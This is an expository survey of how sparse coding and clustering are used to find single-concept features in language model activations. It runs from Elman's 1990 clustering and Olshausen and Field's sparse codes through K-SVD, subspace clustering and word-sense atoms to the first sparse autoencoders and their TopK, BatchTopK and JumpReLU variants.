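# Finding single-concept features in language models with sparse coding and clustering

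## Single-concept features, sparse coding and clustering: the basics

Interpretability research studies how neural networks produce their outputs. One problem in the field is splitting the vectors of numbers inside a language model into parts that each represent a single concept, such as French text, the colour red or the start of a question. Two families of methods try to do this without being given a list of concepts. Sparse coding writes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set. Clustering sorts the vectors into groups of similar ones. The two developed separately, but they are versions of the same equation, and many methods from 2024 onwards combine them.

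### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, and that vector is an activation. It usually has somewhere between a few hundred and many thousand entries. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture built around a running vector called the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one step, slightly simplified, as

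new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Since everything goes into one sum, an activation halfway up the stack mixes whatever the earlier layers have worked out about the token. A feature, in what follows, is a property of the input that the model represents in there, whether or not anybody has found it.

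The most obvious place to look for a feature is a single neuron, meaning one entry of the vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only where the architecture makes individual entries special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no such entries. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to mean anything in particular.

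Some neurons respond to a single concept. Vision models, for example, have neurons that respond to curves. In large language models, such neurons seem to be rare. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

There are two explanations for why a neuron responds to several features, and the less troublesome one is rotation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron. If rotation were the only cause, we would just need to find the right rotation.

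### Superposition

The troublesome explanation is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They demonstrated it in very small networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

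Shi and colleagues show with a calculation why rarity helps. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and independently active with probability p, are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. The number is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is, so a ReLU can read the first feature from the number and the second from its negative. This fails only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, the ReLU reading accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading accounts for 50% however rare the features are.

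A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. This leaves room for many more than n features, but they interfere with each other: when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. The interference stays small if few features are active at once.

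The superposition hypothesis holds that real networks represent more features than they have neurons. If it is right, no rotation of the activations can give every feature its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction, represented by a vector, and an activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the activation must be a linear function of their values.

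The linear representation hypothesis is an assumption, and most of the methods below rely on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. The survey separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The weak version is nearly impossible to falsify, and the strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models.

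Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on how the researcher describes it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my disc" and "your disc" instead.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims within the hypothesis: that the model represents features linearly, and that a linear decoder can recover them. Linear recovery requires more dimensions. Suppose at most s features are active at once. With an unrestricted decoder, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows in proportion to s, and only logarithmically with the total number of features. With a linear decoder, it grows roughly with s². In both cases, a layer can still store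 exponentially many features, provided that few are active at once.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) tests whether language model activations are sums of a few directions. The token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of several small models, including GPT-2, could be fitted with far fewer active directions than random Gaussian data required. In four small BERT models, every layer was sparse by the same measure, especially the first and last. These results support the sparsity assumption, but Gaussian noise is a weak baseline, and a good sparse fit does not prove that the model uses the fitted directions.

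### One equation, two constraints

Write an activation as a row of numbers x. A dictionary D is a table with one direction, or atom, per row. A code z has one number for each atom: how much of that atom to add. The shared problem is to find a D and a code for every activation such that

x ≈ zD

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the existing methods for extracting concepts from networks in this form, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) extended this to recent methods for vision models. The methods differ in the constraints they put on z and D.

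K-means, the standard clustering method, has the harshest constraint on z: one entry equals 1 and all the others equal 0. The product zD is then simply one row of D, and that row is the centroid, the mean of the activations in a cluster. The objective is

minimise Σ ‖x − zD‖², with exactly one nonzero entry in each z, equal to 1

where the sum runs over all activations and ‖·‖² is squared length. The usual algorithm starts from k guessed centroids and alternates two steps:

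1. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the error, so the process settles on a solution. That solution depends on the starting guesses and may not be the best one.

Sparse coding lets z have a few nonzero entries of any size. Deng and colleagues use a common form of the objective:

minimise Σ ( ‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ), with every row of D of length 1

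Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises this sum. The entries must also be zero or positive, as in most recent work on language models. The penalty replaces a count of the nonzero entries, which is much harder to optimise. Without the length constraint, one could double every atom and halve every entry, which would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

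The looser constraint improves accuracy but requires more computation. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) notes that, for a given dictionary, finding the k-means code is trivial (pick the nearest centroid), but finding the best code with a few entries is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method is known. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks used in most recent work, avoid this search by learning to produce the code in one pass.

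Both families also need a way to compare the directions of vectors while ignoring their lengths. The usual choice is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Three colours and two languages

Suppose every activation is the sum of a colour direction (red, green or blue) and a language direction (English or French), with all five directions of length 1 and at right angles to each other. There are six possible activations, and any two that share only a colour or only a language have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

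K-means needs six centroids to reproduce the six activations exactly, one for each combination of colour and language (red English, red French and so on). None of these centroids represents "red" or "French" alone. Asking for three clusters does not reliably recover the three colours, because other groupings can have the same error. If all six activations are equally common, grouping them by colour gives a total squared error of 3, and so does grouping them into "red", "English, green or blue" and "French, green or blue".

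Sparse coding needs five directions, with two nonzero entries in each code. In general, if m attributes with v values each combine freely, clustering needs v^m centroids, while sparse coding needs m × v directions. For four attributes with ten values each, that is 10,000 centroids against 40 directions. Sparse coding also has more data for learning each direction than clustering has for each centroid. If all combinations are equally common, one activation in ten uses a given direction, while one in 10,000 belongs to a given centroid.

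*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes a similar example of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, and compares a code with one neuron per colour-shape pair to a code with separate neurons for colours and for shapes. The advantage of the second code depends on concepts combining freely. If forty concepts never occur together, clustering needs forty centroids and sparse coding needs forty directions, so clustering is the simpler tool.

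The example makes sparse coding look better than it is, though, partly because it uses only five atoms. Five directions are enough, but the method can use more. Coding "red French" as red plus French takes two entries of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single atom pointing at "red French" takes one entry of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If there is room for six atoms, the objective is therefore lower when each atom points at one of the six pairs, which is the k-means answer again.

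Second, the six activations do not determine the five directions. Adding any vector to all three colours and subtracting it from both languages leaves every sum unchanged. The penalty can also be lower for mixed directions than for the clean ones. For example, if we subtract half of the average colour from each colour direction and add half of the average language, and do the opposite to each language direction, the fit stays exact but the average sum of the entries drops from 2 to about 1.78. Real text reduces this ambiguity because many tokens have no colour, and their activations help determine the language directions separately.

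### What "unsupervised" means here

Sparse coding and clustering are both unsupervised, meaning that they use activations without labels. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples, such as text marked as French or not French. It can find only concepts that someone thought to look for, and it can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, in Olah's code with one neuron per colour-shape pair, a linear probe for "red" would work well even though no neuron represents red.

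Unsupervised methods still depend on human choices. Someone has to choose the layer, the text, the dictionary size, and either the number of clusters or the penalty λ. The data alone cannot settle all of these. In k-means, for example, the lowest achievable error never rises as clusters are added, and it reaches zero once every activation has its own cluster. The method returns a numbered list of directions or clusters, without names. A person, or more often now another language model, reads the text where number 4,071 is active and labels it "French". This label is a guess about the direction that further examples can prove wrong, and Zhao stresses that it is not itself evidence.

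### Three demands on a feature

Claims to have "found a feature" run together at least three things.

One requirement is that a feature represents a single concept. The "red French" centroid fails this requirement even though it describes its own cluster perfectly. Looking only at the examples with the highest activations is a weak check, because a direction can respond most strongly to one concept and more weakly to several others. A stricter check uses examples from the whole range of activations, including texts that contain the concept but don't activate the direction.

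Another question is whether the feature affects what the model does, since a model may represent the language of a quoted passage and never use that information. To test this, researchers either remove the feature from the activation (ablation) or add more of its direction (steering), and then observe the output. In Zhao's account, ablation tests whether the feature is necessary for the behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. Both can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so a dramatic effect on a handful of prompts is weak evidence. A feature that affects the output also may not represent a single concept. Adding the "red French" centroid, for example, would very likely change the output, but it would push on two concepts at once.

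The last requirement is that a feature reappears when the method is run again. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data allow only one answer. Often they allow many, as with the shifted colours and languages above. Rocchi and colleagues describe the same problem in vision models, where small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting point lead to very different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well. If a "French" feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to tell whether it reflects something in the model or only that particular run.

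However, reappearing is not sufficient. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the data vary most, normally gives the same answer every time on the same data. When the six activations above are equally common, its first direction is English minus French.

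## Clustering and sparse coding before modern language models, 1990 to 2021

Clustering and sparse coding are both older than modern language models. Researchers were clustering the activations of small language networks by about 1990. Sparse coding came from the study of vision, and researchers applied it to word vectors roughly twenty years later. By then, computer vision researchers had already combined it with clustering.

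### Clustering a small recurrent network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of text. The network was recurrent, so at each step it received the current word and a copy of its hidden activations from the previous step. The text was 10,000 random sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs held no information about which words were alike.

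After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through again and saved the hidden activations, about 27,000 vectors with 150 entries each. He averaged the vectors for each word and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. This method usually starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains, recording the merges as a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, although nobody had given the network these or any of the other categories that appeared. It divided nouns into animate and inanimate, then separated humans from animals and large animals from small ones. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already clustered the activations of a similar network trained on an artificial grammar, and found that the activations encoded the path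 taken through the grammar.

Elman's paper includes an objection from Tony Plate. A hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words. Their averages would therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual activations. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. I don't

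 think this fully answers Plate, because each word has its own input unit, and its occurrences would probably stay together in an untrained network too. Running the same clustering on a network with random weights would have been a more direct test.

In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", whose input unit had never been on during training, and ran the network again without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman took this to mean that the network predicted something like "man" in those contexts. But the network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's position in the tree must have come from the words before it.

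Elman also noticed that two occurrences of one word differed in much the same way as the matching occurrences of another word. For example, the difference between "boy" at the start of a sentence and "boy" at the end was roughly the same as the difference for "girl". This would happen if sentence position had its own direction, added to the direction for the word. A clustering tree cannot express this shared difference, so it has to repeat the split between "start" and "end" under every noun.

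### Sparse coding of natural images

Sparse coding looks for shared parts of this kind. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), used it to study vision. Simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex of mammals, respond to structure at a particular place, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field wanted to know whether looking for a sparse code of natural scenes was enough to produce units like these. For an image patch x, they minimised

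‖x − zD‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ/σ)

where the sum runs over the entries of the code z, σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that penalises spreading activity over many entries. They tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) for S, with similar results. The first of these gives the ‖z‖₁ penalty described above, although here the entries can be negative.

Training alternated between finding the codes for a batch of patches and adjusting the atoms slightly to reduce the error. The patches were 16 × 16 pixels and came from ten photographs of the American northwest. The 192 atoms started at random values. After about 400,000 patches, most atoms had become small striped spots, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Principal component analysis gave patterns that spread across the patch, and most of them did not resemble the patterns that known cells in the cortex respond to.

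Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped. They could also compare their atoms with measurements of real neurons. The atoms had an average frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and about 2 times for simple cells. The match is reasonable but not exact. It shows that sparseness can produce units like simple cells, but not that the cortex uses a sparse code. Researchers who learn a dictionary for a language model have no comparable measurements to check it against.

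*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), by the same two researchers, studies codes with more atoms than the images have effective dimensions, which is the case relevant to superposition.

### K-SVD: k-means with several atoms

Several groups had noticed that learning a dictionary resembles k-means. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, made the connection exact. Their objective is

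minimise Σ ‖x − zD‖², with at most T nonzero entries in each z

and their algorithm alternates between two steps, like k-means:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find an approximate code for each vector, for instance with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time.
2. Update the atoms one by one. For each atom, take the vectors whose codes use it and subtract what all the other atoms contribute. Then find the single direction that best fits the remainders, allowing a different multiple of it for each vector. This direction becomes the new atom, and the multiples become the new code entries.

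The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation, solves the fitting problem in step 2 and gives the method its name. Fitting only the vectors that already use the atom keeps the codes sparse, because the best fit to all the vectors would probably give nearly every one a nonzero entry for the atom.

Earlier methods kept the codes fixed while updating the dictionary. K-SVD updates each atom together with its code entries, so the next atom is fitted to more accurate codes. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the atoms in parallel instead, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and reached a worse solution.

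If T = 1, there are no other atoms to subtract, so the remainders are the vectors themselves. If the single entry must also equal 1, the best atom is the mean of the vectors that use it, and K-SVD becomes k-means. If the entry can vary, K-SVD groups vectors that lie near the same line through the origin, whatever their lengths.

Like k-means, K-SVD can get stuck in a poor solution. To make this less likely, Aharon and colleagues replaced atoms that few vectors used, or that nearly duplicated another atom, with the vector that the dictionary represented worst. In a shorter paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, they tested the method on 1,000 artificial vectors in 20 dimensions. They built each vector from seven atoms of a known dictionary of 30, then added noise. At low noise levels, K-SVD recovered between 94% and 100% of the atoms, but these vectors were built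 as sparse sums of atoms, which is only an assumption for a language model's activations.

### Sparse subspace clustering

K-SVD generalizes k-means by letting a vector use several atoms. Another generalization keeps one cluster per vector but represents each cluster by a flat space instead of a point. For example, photographs of one face under different lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. They don't necessarily gather around a centroid, and a photograph's nearest neighbours often show a different person.

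Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, used sparse coding to find such clusters. The dictionary is the data itself. For each point xᵢ, the method solves

minimise ‖c‖₁, such that xᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ and cᵢ = 0

The last condition stops a point from representing itself. A point in a d-dimensional subspace can normally be rebuilt from d other points in it, while rebuilding it from points outside the subspace usually takes more. A sparse combination therefore tends to consist of points from the same subspace, even if they are far away. For noisy data, Elhamifar and Vidal add error terms to the equation and penalise them.

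The next step turns the coefficients into a graph. Each point is a node, and the link between points i and j has weight

wᵢⱼ = |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|

where cᵢⱼ is the coefficient of one point in the other's combination. Two points are linked if either one uses the other. In the ideal case, the graph falls into separate pieces, one for each subspace.

The final step, spectral clustering, finds these pieces even when a few weak links join them. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains why it works. Give every point a number fᵢ, and measure how much the numbers differ across links:

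½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This sum is zero only if linked points always have the same number. If the graph has k separate pieces, there are k independent ways to achieve this, such as giving 1 to every point in one piece and 0 to all the others. If weak links join the pieces, the sum can still be small. The algorithm treats each assignment of numbers to points as a vector and finds the k perpendicular unit vectors that make the sum smallest. These are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each point now has k numbers, one from each vector, and these are nearly the same for points in the same piece. Running k-means on these numbers gives the clusters.

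#### When points choose the right neighbours

The method depends on selecting each point's neighbours only from that point's own subspace. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that this always happens when the points in each subspace span it and the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. For example, three lines through the origin are independent if they span three dimensions, but not if they lie in one plane. Elhamifar and Vidal also proved that it happens for subspaces that meet only at the origin but are not independent, under a condition that depends on the angles between the subspaces and on how the points are distributed.

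Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2011), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, found a weaker condition, which can hold even when the subspaces intersect. It compares two quantities for each subspace:

- **Spread:** take the solid shape whose corners are the subspace's points and their negatives, leaving out any one point, and find the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it.
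- **Incoherence:** measure how closely points from other subspaces line up with certain directions inside this one.

If the spread is greater than the incoherence for every subspace, all points select only neighbours from their own.

An example shows why spread matters. Suppose that a horizontal plane contains many points of length 1 within 5° of east, and one point due north. Building the northern point from the others in the plane requires subtracting one nearly eastern point from another. Even with the two most widely separated points, the coefficients are about 5.7 and −5.7, so ‖c‖₁ is about 11.5. Now suppose that two other subspaces contain points of length 1 that lie 45° above and 45° below north. Adding 0.71 of each also gives the northern point, with ‖c‖₁ of only about 1.41. Both combinations use two points, but minimizing ‖c‖₁ selects the second, whose points come from the wrong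 subspaces.

Even when each point's neighbours are chosen correctly, the points of a subspace with four or more dimensions can form several disconnected pieces, so that one true group is split into several clusters. Elhamifar and Vidal did not see this in their experiments, but they proposed an extra penalty that encourages points to share neighbours.

The method grouped tracked points in 155 videos by the object they moved with. Its average error was 2.2%, against 2.6% to 5.4% for the other methods. When it grouped photographs of faces by person, its error was 1.9% with two people and 10.9% with ten. The next best method had an error of 22.9% with ten people. Every method was given the correct number of clusters, which nobody knows for the concepts in a language model.

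*Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) extended the guarantees to noisy data. A 2026 theory of how dictionaries capture curved features builds on subspace clustering. The original method, by Elhamifar and Vidal, is hard to use directly on language models because it needs a coefficient for every pair of points, or a trillion coefficients for a million activations. They left very large datasets to future work.

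### Word senses as sums of atoms

Researchers began applying sparse coding to language through word embeddings. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. A single vector seems a poor fit for a word like "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for such a word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, then

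v ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors that the senses would have if somebody had labelled every occurrence by hand. The argument uses a simplified statistical model of text, in which a word's vector is a fixed linear function of its average context. The average context of "tie" is the average for the clothing sense and the average for the match sense, mixed in proportion to how often each occurs.

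Arora and colleagues tested the formula by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and comparing the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. The formula is a good approximation, though it is less accurate when much of the vocabulary is ambiguous.

Knowing that a word's vector is a sum does not reveal its parts. To find them, Arora and colleagues made words share atoms, so that a "clothing" atom, for example, would help to represent "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". They used sparse coding to learn roughly 2,000 of these "atoms of discourse". According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), each word was represented by at most five atoms. Arora and colleagues reported that the atoms captured English word senses about as well as a competent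 non-native speaker, and significantly better than clustering methods.

Arora and colleagues describe sparse coding as a form of overlapping clustering, in which each word can belong to several clusters. They also found that a cluster's raw centroid can be a misleading summary of a word sense, even when the cluster contains useful information. When they clustered 1,000 contexts of the word "access" into five groups, the words nearest to one centroid were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied the linear function from their theory, the nearest words became "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

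These atoms are good evidence that sparse coding can separate meanings that nobody labelled, but weaker evidence about how a neural network works. A table of word vectors summarises which words occur together, and it has no later layers where researchers could test whether an atom affects anything.

*xSense* (2018) trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings, an approach closer to later practice. It linked the autoencoder's decoder directions to the discourse atoms of Arora and colleagues.

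### Clusters and dictionaries in BERT

BERT, a transformer from 2018, gives a word a different vector in each sentence, which made it possible to look for a word's senses by clustering its occurrences. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a tool that runs 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word through BERT and plots the word's activations in two dimensions. The plots generally show clear clusters for different senses. The plot for "die" has three clusters, and the occurrences in one of them are roughly ordered by the number of people dying. A direction inside that cluster could capture this order, which a cluster label such as "death" would miss.

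The plots use UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when it reduces the data to two dimensions. It can distort the distances between groups, so a clear gap in a plot does not prove that there is one in the activations. The researchers recognised that the plots needed quantitative support.

Similarity is also hard to measure in these models because most activations fall within a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. A shared offset is enough to cause this. For example, adding the same offset of length 3 to two perpendicular vectors of length 1 raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9 if the offset is perpendicular to both.

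Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds within the cone, and argued that the activations are isotropic (spread evenly in all directions) once this structure is taken into account. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tested a similar idea by running k-means and subtracting each cluster's mean. This made the activations of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, almost isotropic, but those of GPT-2 remained far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the results may disagree because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy with cosine similarity. If so, whether clusters explain the shape of the space depends partly on how isotropy is measured.

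*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied sparse coding to transformer activations. Its hypothesis, extended from the one about word embeddings, is that each activation is a sparse sum of "transformer factors" with nonnegative coefficients. The researchers learned a single dictionary for activations from different layers, so a factor's strength can be compared across layers. To interpret a factor, they looked at the inputs that activated it most strongly and used LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a result.

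This is close to how researchers use sparse autoencoders today. Both tools show which text activates a factor, but neither tests whether the model uses it. A factor could have a clear meaning because the text itself contains a regular pattern, a worry Plate had also raised about Elman's tree.

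## The first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2024

Most of the sparse coding methods above search for the code of each activation separately, in many small steps. From late 2022, researchers replaced this search with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which produce the code in a single pass. The units in an SAE's middle layer are its latents. Each latent has a decoder direction, the atom it adds to the reconstruction when active.

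### A test with known features

In December 2022, a small team released an interim report on an experiment with artificial data. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the "true" features and built each activation by adding about five of them, each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Then they trained an SAE with 512 latents to reconstruct the activations, with the usual penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the codes.

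An SAE might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions, so the team also measured how well it recovered the true ones. For each true feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over all the features. The SAE recovered almost all the features for values of λ spanning about a factor of ten. When λ was too small, the SAE reconstructed the activations accurately but learned the wrong directions. Recovery stayed good even with eight times as many latents as features.

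The team then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model, whose true features are unknown. On the artificial data, they had found indirect signs of a good λ and dictionary size, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. On the language model, these signs were inconclusive, and the average similarity between the best-matching directions of two dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The experiment therefore showed that an SAE can recover features from data that are sparse sums of directions, but not that a language model's activations are such sums.

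### Why an autoencoder?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes what the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic tried before settling on SAEs. One approach was to avoid superposition altogether by training language models whose neurons are rarely active. Even in models with only one active neuron at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Training can favour a neuron that mixes two contexts over one that responds to a single context, even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose four equally common contexts, A to D, are each followed by their own next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to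 both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The team therefore decided to decompose the activations of an ordinary model after training. They tried several classic dictionary learning methods but chose an SAE for two reasons. First, it could handle a very large dataset, in their case 8 billion activations. Second, they worried that the classic methods were too powerful. Finding the best sparse code is NP-hard, so a single layer of a language model can't be doing it, and an exhaustive search might extract information from the activations that the model can't use. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is.

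The second reason is an argument rather than an experimental result. A one-pass encoder can also give a worse code than a search would, even with the same dictionary.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

With the activation x written as a row of numbers, as before, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

z = ReLU((x − b)E + c)

x̂ = zD + b

The first line is the encoder. E has one column per latent, c holds one learned offset per latent, and b is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The second line is the decoder, where D is the dictionary and x̂ is the reconstruction. The loss, averaged over activations, is

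‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

with every row of D of length 1. This is the same objective as in sparse coding. The difference is that z can no longer take any value that lowers the loss, because it has to come from the encoder.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which built on the interim report, used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder. Bricken and colleagues learned the two separately. In a replication that appeared with their paper, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5. The decoder direction should match the feature, while the encoder vector should detect it without reacting to similar features. It therefore helps if two latents with similar decoder directions have encoder vectors that point further apart.

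One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8,192 at a time, shuffled so that each batch came from many different texts.
2. Run the encoder to get the codes.
3. Run the decoder to get the reconstructions, and compute the loss.
4. Work out how a small change to each entry of E, D, b and c would affect the loss.
5. Change every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
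6. Rescale each row of D to length 1.

Bricken and colleagues repeated this a million times. Before step 5, they removed the part of each update that would only change the length of a decoder direction, which lowered the loss slightly.

The length constraint closes the loophole described earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the atoms' lengths vary and multiplies each entry in the penalty by the length of its atom, so stretching an atom no longer lowers the penalty.

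### Dead latents

When a latent's ReLU outputs zero for an activation, the reconstruction error on that activation can't change the latent's weights. A latent that outputs zero for every activation therefore stops learning, and researchers call it dead.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents at four points during training. They found latents that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps and gave each one a new decoder direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The new encoder vector pointed the same way but was short, so that the revived latent would be only weakly active at first and disturb the others as little as possible.

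Larger SAEs tend to have a larger share of dead latents. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead at the end of training. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialized each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder direction and added a second loss term that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents missed. With these changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

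### Four rules for choosing the active latents

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that one latent has exactly the right direction and its feature has strength a. The SAE then chooses the entry z that minimises

(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2. The penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes every active latent too small by λ/2, even though its direction is perfect. Features weaker than λ/2 get a latent value of zero.

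ReLU also makes it hard to remove false activations without underestimating real ones. Suppose a latent's encoder gives about 5 when the feature is present, and anything from −1 to 1 when it is absent, because other features interfere. ReLU lets through the false values between 0 and 1. Lowering the latent's offset by 1 removes them, but also reduces the correct 5 to 4. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a similar illustration in *Jumping Ahead* to explain why newer designs decide which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are.

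**TopK**, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error and there is no shrinkage. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly, instead of trying different values of λ. At the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. TopK was still in use in 2026, when *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, a study of reasoning in language models, used it to avoid shrinkage.

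The drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, however much the activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced **BatchTopK**, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get a single active latent and others more than 80. After training, when there may be no batch, the method instead keeps every value above a fixed threshold, which is the average, over many training batches, of the smallest value kept.

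**JumpReLU**, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives every latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so in the example above, a threshold of 1 removes the false values and keeps the 5. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, which the L1 penalty only approximates.

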